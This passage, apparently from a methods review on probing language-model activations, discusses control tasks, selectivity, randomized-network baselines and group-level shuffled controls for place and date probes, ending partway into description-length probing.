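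If the model had a flat map that was merely rotated, stretched or in different units, a linear probe could convert it with two weights and a constant per coordinate, so more components can help only if they contain more information about position. The model's map might be bent, and the probe might need other components to straighten it. Or the first components might separate broad regions, which gets the order roughly right, while later ones separate countries, which the probe then puts in place one by one. A curve of scores against k is consistent with either case, but it does show that something closely related to position is among the strongest differences between the activations.

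Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 components, mainly to compare them fairly with word vectors of that length. The scores hardly changed.

| Model | Target | All components | 300 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | latitude | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B | longitude | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B | year of death | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-2.8B | latitude | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-2.8B | longitude | 0.79 | 0.78 |
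| Pythia-2.8B | year of death | 0.70 | 0.67 |

For Llama-2-7B, keeping 300 components removed 93% of the dimensions and lowered the scores by at most 0.02, so the high scores don't depend on thousands of free weights. But 300 components are still enough, in principle, to give each of the 273 countries and territories its own direction. The cut did more damage to finer detail, lowering the correlation between predicted and true latitude for places within the same country from 0.35 to 0.29. Keeping far fewer components would leave fewer directions for separating countries, but it would also discard more of the detail that a real map should have.

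Limiting the probe doesn't ensure that the geometry it finds extends beyond the training data either. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets, where the depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. A ridge probe on 64-dimensional activations predicted depth with an R² of 0.44 on strings like those it was trained on. When they trained it on strings at most 4 deep and tested it on strings at least 8 deep, R² fell to −1.00. The correlation was still 0.38, so predictions tended to rise with true depth but were far from the actual values.

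Sharma and colleagues then tried penalties from 1 to 1,000 and reducing the activations to 8, 16 or 32 components. No setting gave a positive R² on deeper or longer strings. The penalties may have been mild, since the activations weren't rescaled and the training data contained thousands of tokens, but a stronger penalty wouldn't have helped, because ridge pulls predictions toward the training mean. That mean was about 1, while the mean depth of the test strings was about 5, so always predicting 1 would have given an R² of roughly −2.

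## What is a control task, and what does selectivity measure?

The formulas for random targets show how much a probe can memorize, but they rest on assumptions that real activations don't meet. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring memorization on the activations themselves. They train the same kind of probe twice on the same activations, once with the real labels and once on a control task, which uses random labels that follow a fixed rule. The method comes from research on grammar, and most of the arguments about it concern probes that predict a word's part of speech.

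### One random tag for each word

In part-of-speech tagging, every word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, adjective or adverb. Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists tagged by hand. To build the control task, they independently drew a random tag for each distinct word, with each tag as likely as it is in real text. Every occurrence of a word got the same tag.

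Suppose the draw makes "run" an adverb. The word then counts as an adverb in both "a morning run" and "they run", in training and test sentences alike. Knowledge of grammar can't help a probe predict this tag. The probe has to identify "run" from the word's activation and have the tag for "run" stored in its weights.

No probe can know the random tag of a word that is missing from the training sentences, so control accuracy has a ceiling:

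$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1-s)\,c$$

Here s is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest. If s is 97% and c is 10%, the ceiling is 97.3%.

The control task depends on each word keeping the same tag. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could be expected to beat guessing on new sentences, just as no probe can predict random latitudes for new towns. With one tag per word, a probe that memorizes the tags also scores well on test sentences that reuse those words, so held-out accuracy can't reveal this. Hewitt and Liang point out that the usual practice of regularizing until training and test accuracy are close is therefore not enough. Countries in the places data raise the same problem, because places from one country appear in both the training and test sets.

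Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that correctly predicts 97% of the real tags and 70% of the random tags has a selectivity of 27 points.

### How much the probes could memorize

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions through two recurrent layers. The table shows their results for the first layer, in percent. The default linear probe has no restrictions, and the default MLP has 1,000 hidden units. Dropout randomly sets some of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, here with probability 0.4.

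| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The default MLP is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points better on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity rather than from anything nonlinear in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorizes a lot, though a probe can score well on random tags without storing many of them, because a few hundred common words make up more than half of ordinary English text.

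Several restraints raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. The most effective for tagging was to reduce the activation to ten numbers, either by giving the MLP ten hidden units or by limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10. The probe can still learn real tags this way because thousands of nouns can share one direction, whereas random tags are assigned word by word. Training on fewer sentences also worked for tagging, since real tags take fewer examples to learn. Weight decay, which penalizes squared weights as ridge does, worked too, but only at the right strength. Dropout, then the most popular restraint, raised the linear probe's selectivity but slightly lowered the MLP's.

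The last row of the table shows that cutting the MLP to ten units lowered its accuracy by 12.2 points on random tags but only 0.1 points on real ones. So the larger MLP could have memorized far more words, but doing so would have added almost nothing to its accuracy on real tags. Selectivity measures how much a probe is able to memorize from the given activations, not how much of its real score came from memorization. The difference between 97.3 and 92.8 is therefore not the share of words that the MLP tagged without memorizing them.

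Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. (In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked".) For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which were to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was −0.7, although it found the right word on the real task more often than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the better choice here, because some information about sentence structure isn't available to a bilinear probe.

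### Comparing layers and untrained networks

Ranking representations by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. The next table compares ELMo's two layers with Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, a recurrent network with random weights that takes ELMo's context-free word vectors as input. The random-tag scores are the published accuracies minus the published selectivities.

| Activations | Linear, real | Linear, random | Linear, selectivity | MLP, real | MLP, random | MLP, selectivity |
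|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Both probes are more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but more selective on the second. With the linear probe, selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second layer, and all of this gain comes from the random tags, where accuracy drops by 6.0 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and probes use word identity as a clue to the part of speech. That is plausible, but a layer in which words are harder to identify doesn't necessarily represent grammar better, and they leave open which of the two layers does.

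The untrained network also serves as a baseline. An MLP tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from it than from ELMo's second layer, which might suggest that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the second layer can't rely on word identity as much, and so must use something that ELMo learned. But the MLP still recalls 88.2% of the random tags from the second layer, so word identity remains available to it for most words.

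Researchers used untrained networks as baselines before control tasks existed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, cites several studies in which probes decoded significant information from randomized networks. Unlike a control task, which randomizes the labels, an untrained baseline randomizes the network, so it measures how much of a probe's score comes from the input and the architecture. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), these accounted for nearly all of the score. Probes predicted chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from a network's activations, and an untrained copy of the network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained one 0.586.

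*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. It takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The test fits a probe to the trained network and to B randomized copies, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

One test compared BERT, an early language model from Google, with 100 randomized copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing did, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomized copies. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the vectors for single tokens and survives a pass through random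 layers.

The same paper applies the test to Gurnee and Tegmark's world places in a very small model, Pythia-160m. The randomized copies keep the trained token vectors but have random weights in the layers above. The token vectors alone, averaged over the tokens of a name, gave an R² of about 0.45, and it was still about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers improved on this only slightly, but by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations because the randomized copies differ very little from one another.

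*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model learns to encode space explicitly, beyond what the token vectors contain. The test shows that training the layers added something a linear probe can use, but this could equally be better knowledge of which country a place is in. Token vectors also aren't an especially strong baseline. Garg's predictors reached 0.61 on world places from spelling alone.

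### Should a probe be as strong as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which an activation R reduces the uncertainty about a tag T:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

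H(T) is the uncertainty before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) exactly, so they use a probe's average loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, which is never smaller in expectation. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, restricting a probe only makes the estimate worse.

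Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under this definition, a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its tags as the plain text does. Two different sentences practically never produce the same activations, so the activations determine the sentence. Likewise, the name "Grenoble" determines a latitude, so by this measure the name is as informative about latitude as any activation in Llama-2. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language or geography and nothing about the model.

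Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model might still make information easier to extract, and suggest that future work should define this ease rigorously. This considerably weakens their case against restricted probes, because any measure of how easily a probe can extract a property has to account for the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure of ease in bits and tests it on the same random tags.

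Pimentel and colleagues also make a more specific criticism of the random tags. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger has to decide from context. In the control task, "love" always gets the same random tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. It returns the tag recorded in training, or the most common tag if the word is unfamiliar. Maximizing selectivity therefore means choosing a probe that memorizes badly, and they ask why anyone should penalize memorization when learning a language involves so much of it.

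The answer depends on where the memorized facts are stored. If the language model has stored that Toulouse is in France, a probe that extracts this fact reveals something about the model. If the probe's own weights contain the latitude of Toulouse, its success shows only that it can distinguish the model's activation for Toulouse from those for other towns. The objection does hold against choosing a probe by selectivity alone, since a probe can be too weak to find information that is there.

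Pimentel and colleagues propose an alternative called control functions, which change the activations instead of the labels. The method replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, regardless of context, and measures how much information is lost. When the fixed vectors came from fastText, which learns one vector per word, the estimated loss for a multilingual version of BERT was positive in only five of 11 languages. In English it was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true loss cannot be negative, so this estimate reflects the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that parts of speech are a poor test of what context adds, because most words are barely ambiguous.

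Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They write a probe's loss as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

where KL is the amount by which the probe falls short of an ideal one. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so they defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction as valid. They also argue that control tasks and control functions have nearly identical errors, and Belinkov repeats that the two are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

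Both parts of this claim look too strong. To show that the errors differ only by irrelevant terms, Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task they aren't, because each label depends on the word and the activation identifies the word. If they were independent, the linear probe couldn't have recalled 71.2% of the labels on new sentences. For practical evidence, Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). Since all of these correlations are weak, the result mostly shows that the ranking of probes depends on details of the measurement.

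### The score depends on the activations too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values. They compared a linear classifier, an MLP and probing via prompting, which trains 200 vectors placed before the sentence and has the model itself output the tag.

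| Probe | Trained, real | Trained, random | Trained, selectivity | Reset, real | Reset, random | Reset, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

Random-tag accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Between the trained model and the reset model, it falls from 48.75 to 35.76 for the linear classifier and from 74.48 to 7.66 for prompting. The two kinds of control also lead to different conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, but on the reset model it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.58), which suggests that it learns very little by itself.

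In Hewitt and Liang's earlier results, the linear probe's random-tag accuracy also varied with the activations, from 65.2 to 75.7 across three sets. Their probe memorized tags most easily from the untrained network, whereas memorizing from the reset GPT-2 is much harder than from the trained one. One likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset every parameter. "Untrained" can therefore mean quite different baselines, so a study should specify which parameters it randomized.

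Selectivity ranks the probes in the table questionably, but it clearly separates the trained model from the reset one. All three methods have a selectivity of at most 5.48 on the reset model, which has learned no grammar, and at least 19.80 on the trained one. The linear classifier and the MLP also score similarly on real and random tags on the reset model, which suggests that they mainly recall each word's tag.

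A selectivity score is harder to interpret on its own, because it also depends on how difficult the random task is compared with the real one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured selectivity for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative throughout for two of the properties: a word's depth in the sentence structure and its distance from the word it depends on. Both vary with context, while the random labels depend only on the word's identity, which a linear probe can easily extract. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so a negative score doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about a property. For many of the other properties, the control score hardly changed, so selectivity changed by almost the same amount as the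 score on the real task.

The rule for assigning labels also matters, because giving each word a random label reveals only whether a probe memorizes words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a different shortcut, in which a probe infers an activation's position in a sequence and predicts the success rate typical of that position. One of its controls gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels outscored those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, so they must have used more than position.

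Some tasks offer no obvious rule for assigning control labels. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count characters, omits control tasks on the grounds that its task has no word-to-label mapping that a probe could memorize. That may justify omitting this control, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

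### Rules that cover many words

Despite these objections, control tasks remain standard advice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting them with every probe and interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That interpretation goes too far, but the recommendation is sensible because a control score shows how much a given probe could have memorized from given activations and makes two probes on the same activations easier to compare.

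This is because the random tags are independent from word to word, so no rule covers more than one word. Real tags do follow such rules, and a probe can learn them from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang found a likely example among the MLP's errors. It often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators treat it as singular. They suspect that the MLP detected signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper name, and combined them into a category. A linear probe made this mistake much less often. Combining features in this way helps with random tags only where it helps to identify single words, so subtracting the control score doesn't remove its contribution to the score on real tags.

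For coordinates, this is the contribution in dispute. A control task that gives every town its own random latitude wouldn't show whether a probe had learned the countries' latitudes from its training labels. The control score would be about zero or below, so selectivity would be at least about as high as the held-out R². Wang and colleagues found this in probes for the statistics of words and short phrases, where no word or phrase appeared in both the training and the test data. The control R² was negative, so selectivity was higher than the original score. Such high selectivity rules out only the memorization of single towns, which a good score on held-out towns already rules out. To test whether the probe has learned where countries are, the control would have to assign random positions to whole countries.

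## How can a control task be built when each place appears once?

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random tag, and it can detect memorization because the same words appear in both the training and test sets. Each place appears in only one of the two sets, so a well-tuned probe trained on random coordinates will score about zero on the test places whether or not it can memorize. Subtracting that control score therefore barely changes the score on the real coordinates.

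For example, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, trained linear probes on models that answer questions about images. The probes predicted whether one object was to the left of another, to its right, in front of it or behind it. The researchers trained each probe on 800 examples and tested it on examples from other scenes. With true labels, test accuracy averaged 99.8% over seven models. With permuted labels, the probes fitted 99.1% of the training examples, but their test accuracy was 24.5%, where chance is 25%.

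Ma and colleagues correctly conclude that memorization can't explain the 0.998, but testing on new scenes had already ruled it out. A probe of any capacity would have scored about 0.25 on this control, so the selectivity of 0.753 is just accuracy minus chance. The informative number is 0.991, which shows that these probes can memorize almost any labels for a training set of this size.

### What shuffled labels can test

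Shuffling the labels is still a useful check on the procedure. A probe can score well on meaningless labels if copies of the test examples are in the training data, if most examples share one label, or if the researcher reports the best of many layers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffling only as such a check. It permutes the training labels but not the test labels, to test whether the score depends on the link between activations and labels. A separate control, trained on short character sequences, measures how well the labels can be predicted from the text alone.

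Other recent studies use shuffled labels to measure probe capacity, which doesn't work when no item appears in both the training and test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns one random answer letter to each question in a visual benchmark and treats above-chance accuracy on these letters as a sign of probe capacity. But with five-fold cross-validation over questions, no probe can predict the random letters of questions it wasn't trained on better than chance. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the model's sequence and below 10 at another, and this difference most likely comes only from accuracy on the real labels.

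Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, used the activations of a robot's control model to predict how much of the robot's task remained. This target is continuous, as it is for coordinate probes. They trained MLP probes with up to 1,024 hidden units on true and shuffled labels, and split the data by trajectory (one complete run of a task). Even the largest probes scored much better on true labels than on shuffled ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the layer itself makes progress decodable. But no probe, however wide, can predict shuffled labels on new trajectories, so extra capacity could not have closed the gap by improving the control score.

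At least one study of coordinate probes has a control of this kind. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the positions of 3,527 cities, and separately for those of 249 countries and territories. They permuted the coordinates, retrained the probe, and averaged the control error over ten permutations. Instead of a difference, they report the proportional reduction in error:

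$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

For cities, the MLP probe's PER ranged from 0.42 on GPT-2 to 0.59 on the larger version of BERT. The test cities weren't in the training data, so the control error should be about what guessing would give, or somewhat worse. PER then measures the improvement over guessing, much as R² does. These scores show that the activations are related to position, but the probe could get them if the activations encoded only which country each city is in.

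### Testing what the probe has stored

Memorization of single places does show up on the training data, so one remedy is to compare how well the probe fits real and random labels on that data. *Grounding Natural Language Instructions* (2021), whose probes predict where an element is on a screen, uses training data only for the random labels. It defines selectivity as the difference between the test loss on real labels and the training loss on random ones. This can reveal a probe that is expressive enough to overfit random labels. But a probe can also do worse on test data because the real task is hard. The difference combines the two effects, so comparing both fits on the training data is cleaner.

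How much the comparison reveals depends on the number of examples (n) and the number of activation components (d). In Ma and colleagues' study, the probes fitted the true training labels perfectly and 0.991 of the permuted ones. The study used 800 examples and activations of at least 896 components, so a probe could fit almost any labels. The two models with 896 components had the lowest permuted fits, 0.980 and 0.959. With 31,668 places and 4,096 components, an unpenalized probe would fit about 13% of the variance of random latitudes and close to 90% of the variance of real ones. That gap would show that real latitudes follow some rule the probe can use, but not which rule, because a probe that used only each place's country would also fit real latitudes much better than random ones.

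Another remedy is to put each name into several sentences, so that places recur. Every place gets one random position, and the probe trains on some of the sentences and is tested on the rest. The sentences must differ before the name, since in models like Llama-2 words after the name can't affect its activation. Liétard and colleagues already had suitable sentences, "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X".

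A high control score in this design means that the probe can recognize individual places in new sentences and has stored their positions. It can store only a limited number. For example, if the sentences barely changed the activations, an unpenalized linear probe on the 768 components of the smaller BERT could fit only about 22% of the variance of random latitudes for 3,527 cities.

The drawback is that the real task changes too. When "Toulouse" appears in both training and test sentences, a probe can memorize its latitude on the real task as well, so its score is no longer comparable with published scores on places not seen in training. Selectivity would then correct for a kind of memorization that couldn't have raised the published scores.

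### Random positions for whole countries

Countries recur without any new sentences, because a random split puts French towns in both the training and test data. A group-level control can therefore assign each country a random position and split the data by place, as the published probes do. One way is to shuffle the countries' average positions and keep each town's offset from its country's average. If France gets Peru's position, a town two degrees north of the French average moves to two degrees north of the Peruvian average. A probe can then place held-out French towns correctly only if it has learned France's new position from the French towns in its training data. For dates, the groups could be centuries or decades.

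A within-group control instead leaves each country where it is and shuffles the true coordinates among its towns. A probe trained on the shuffled coordinates can do no better than predict the country's average, so the drop from its score on the true coordinates measures how much information the activations contain about a town's position within its country.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both kinds of control, with positions in a text in place of countries. The study copies single activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where the model must answer immediately. A linear probe predicts from the copied activation whether the answer will be correct. Activations from early positions lead to correct answers more often than those from late positions, so the controls address the possibility that the probe relies on position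 alone. Positions recur as countries do, because every long enough chain of reasoning has a tenth token, including chains for questions outside the training data.

The table shows AUROC averaged over 25 tasks, at one layer per model. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so chance is 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
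|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Under both controls, the probes beat chance on new questions, which they couldn't do if labels were shuffled freely among all activations. The middle column shows that the probes can partly identify an activation's position and attach an arbitrary label to it. The control in the last column preserves each position's true success rate, and its results show that these rates explain little of the real score. These are averages, and the results varied by task. On Llama, the probes for multistep arithmetic and for counting objects had almost the same real score (0.88), but the within-position control scored 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.53 for counting, so position was a much more useful shortcut for arithmetic.

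### Three toy representations

A toy example shows why a high score on random country positions doesn't mean that the probe invented the map.

Suppose there are 100 countries with equally many towns, and enough training towns that estimation error is negligible. Latitude and longitude are unrelated and equally spread out, and 90% of the variance of each lies between countries, a figure chosen for illustration. The activations could take three forms. The first is a country code, with one feature per country that is on only for towns there. The second is a map, consisting of just the town's latitude and longitude. The third contains both. The table gives a linear probe's held-out R² for each form.

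| Activation | True positions | Countries' positions shuffled | Towns shuffled within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country code | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Map | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Country code and map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Given only the country code, the probe learns one latitude per country, whether or not that latitude is the true one. Selectivity against the group-level control is 0, as it should be, because all the geometry came from the labels.

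With the map alone, the probe predicts latitude using two weights and a constant, which are the same for all 100 countries. No choice of these three numbers can move France to Peru, Peru to Japan and the other 98 countries to unrelated places. The control score is slightly above zero because towns keep their offsets and because the random positions correlate a little with the true ones by chance. Selectivity is 0.97.

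If the activation contains both a map and a country code, the probe can use the code to correct the map. Say the French average is 46 degrees north and the control moves it to 9 degrees south. The probe gives the map's latitude a weight of 1 and the French feature a weight of −55, so a town at 48 degrees north gets 48 − 55 = −7, which matches its latitude in the control task. Selectivity is 0 again, although the activation contains a perfect map. **Low selectivity therefore shows only that the probe could have placed the countries without a map, not that a map is absent.**

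The within-country control helps separate the first activation from the third. The score drops by 0.10 for the activation with both and not at all for the country code. But a longer list of codes would also produce a drop. Suppose the activation held no map, only a code for each of ten regions in each country, and the regions accounted for 90% of the variance within countries. The three scores would be 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90, nearly the same as for the activation with a perfect map.

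The within-country control can also miss a real map. If an activation held two numbers that put every town at its country's true average position, shuffling the towns within each country wouldn't change the probe's score, so selectivity would be 0. The group-level control would detect this map, because two numbers can't fit 100 random positions. It makes sense to run both controls, since each can fail where the other works.

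Real activations probably resemble the third row or the regional codes much more than the second row. A model that represents Toulouse well enough to predict the text around it presumably represents that Toulouse is French. In all six sets of representations that Liétard and colleagues compared, cities in the same country were on average more similar than cities in different countries, though sometimes only slightly. If so, a full ridge probe on Llama-2 would score well on random country positions, and the resulting low selectivity would not help settle the dispute about maps. High selectivity would be more informative, because it would mean that the probe couldn't place countries at arbitrary positions.

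A restricted probe would make the control sharper. With G countries, a linear probe on k principal components can fit at most about k/(G − 1) of the variance between randomly placed countries, by the same argument as for towns with random latitudes. For the 273 countries and territories in the world data, ten components can fit at most about 4% of this variance, while 300 are enough to fit all of it. If ten components predicted the countries' true positions well but fitted only 4% of the variance between random ones, the countries' arrangement would have to come largely from the language model. Gurnee and Tegmark have already measured scores for a range of k, so only the measurement with shuffled countries would be new.

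By the same formula, the control is much weaker when there are few groups. The news headlines cover only 11 years, so five components could fit about half of the variance between randomly placed years. Grouping by month would make the random placements much harder for the probe to fit, but a month's headlines may not have enough in common for a probe to recognize the month.

### Differences in R², penalties and repeated draws

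Selectivity is harder to interpret for R² than for accuracy, because R² has no lower limit. In the earlier worst case, an unpenalized probe with 4,000 training entities and 4,096 components has a held-out R² of about −3.3 on a real signal and −42 on random targets. Its selectivity would be almost 39, even though it predicts far worse than guessing the mean. A study that reports selectivity for a coordinate probe should therefore report both scores, not only the difference.

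Ratios have the same problem. Liétard and colleagues used fixed penalties for their linear probes, including those that predicted countries' populations. On that task, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six sets of representations but also the best PER, 0.372, because its control error was unusually high.

Retuning λ for each draw of the control largely prevents this by keeping the control score near zero when individual places have random coordinates. In a group-level control, the random positions are learnable, and the best λ for them may be quite different from the best λ for the true positions. Apart from tuning errors, reusing the real probe's λ can then only make the control score too low on average, and so make selectivity too high. The chain-of-thought study reuses the real probe's λ in its controls, so its selectivities may be somewhat too high.

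Training fits are an exception. They are meant to show how much the published probe could have memorized, so λ should stay at its published value. Retuning λ on random coordinates would make the probe appear unable to memorize anything.

One draw of random labels isn't enough either. In Ma and colleagues' study, the control accuracy for one model had a standard deviation of 0.114 over five permutations, even with 1,139 test examples. If the probe's errors were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 0.013. The actual figure is probably higher because many test examples resemble each other, so a probe gets whole batches right or wrong together. A group-level control should vary for a similar reason, since each draw contains only as many random positions as there are countries. In the toy example, the map's average control score is 0.03, but a single draw could easily give 0.05.

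The problem also affects methods that don't fit a probe. Feuerstein and colleagues build a time axis by subtracting the vectors of early texts from those of late texts. In their random control, they assign texts to the two groups at random instead of by date, and expect correlations near zero. That should hold on average over many draws, but in a single draw one group will usually be somewhat older by chance, which tilts the axis toward or away from the true direction of time.

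### Has anyone run a group-level control?

No published study of place or date probes in language models seems to assign random positions to whole countries or periods. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the problem of country features, but they address it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data.

The closest match comes from satellite imagery. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, predicted the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from vectors that models had computed from satellite data. For their control, they reassigned the central positions of whole blocks of farms and kept each farm's offset from its block's center. They drew 999 such assignments and repeated the entire ridge procedure for each one, including the choice of λ. None of the draws matched the true coordinates, which gives p = 1/1,000,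 the smallest value possible with 999 draws. (With five draws, as in Ma and colleagues' study, p can't fall below 1/6.)

This control uses the labels of a group-level control but splits the data differently. Zhang and colleagues kept farms within 25 km of each other on the same side of the split, and appear to have kept whole blocks together as well. A probe then has no training farms from which to learn a test block's random position. The control therefore tests whether the link between the vectors and location is statistically significant, and does so better than shuffling single farms because it accounts for the similarity between neighboring farms. It doesn't measure whether a probe could have memorized where the blocks are, since that would require each block to have farms in both the training and the test data.

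The choice of groups also matters. In their data, Spain has 231 of the 284 farms, so shuffling countries instead of blocks would have moved most of the farms together, and the control score would have depended largely on where Spain ended up in each draw. The same could happen with any dataset of places dominated by one country. Dividing the largest countries into regions would reduce the problem.

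## What does description length add to a score?

A held-out score measures how well the finished probe predicts, but not how much it had to learn from its labels. A probe that reads latitude along a single direction can have the same R² as one that has stored a latitude for every country, even though the second has to learn far more from the training data. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov propose measuring, in bits, both the probe's errors and how much it had to learn.

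### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations for the same words, but only the sender knows the part-of-speech tags and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending each of K equally likely tags takes log₂ K bits. For Hewitt and Liang's 45 tags, that is about 5.5 bits per word, or about 5,200 kilobits for the 950,028 words in their training sentences.

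A probe shortens the message. If it gives the correct tag y a probability of p(y | x), the sender needs only −log₂ p(y | x) bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. The sender must also transmit the probe, because the receiver doesn't have it.

The variational code transmits the probe's weights θ. Beforehand, both sides agree on a distribution α of plausible weights. After training, the sender describes the weights by a narrower distribution β, which is tight where the exact value matters and loose where it doesn't. The total length is

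$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)}\right]$$

The first term is the description length of the probe, measured by how far β departs from α, so a weight that stays at its default adds almost nothing. The sum is the description length added by the probe's errors. Training minimizes both terms together.

With the online code, the sender never transmits any weights. The labels go out in S − 1 blocks after a first batch of t₁ labels, which the sender transmits without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch, with the same procedure and random seed, and so arrive at identical weights. The sender uses this probe for the next block, both sides retrain on everything so far, and so on:

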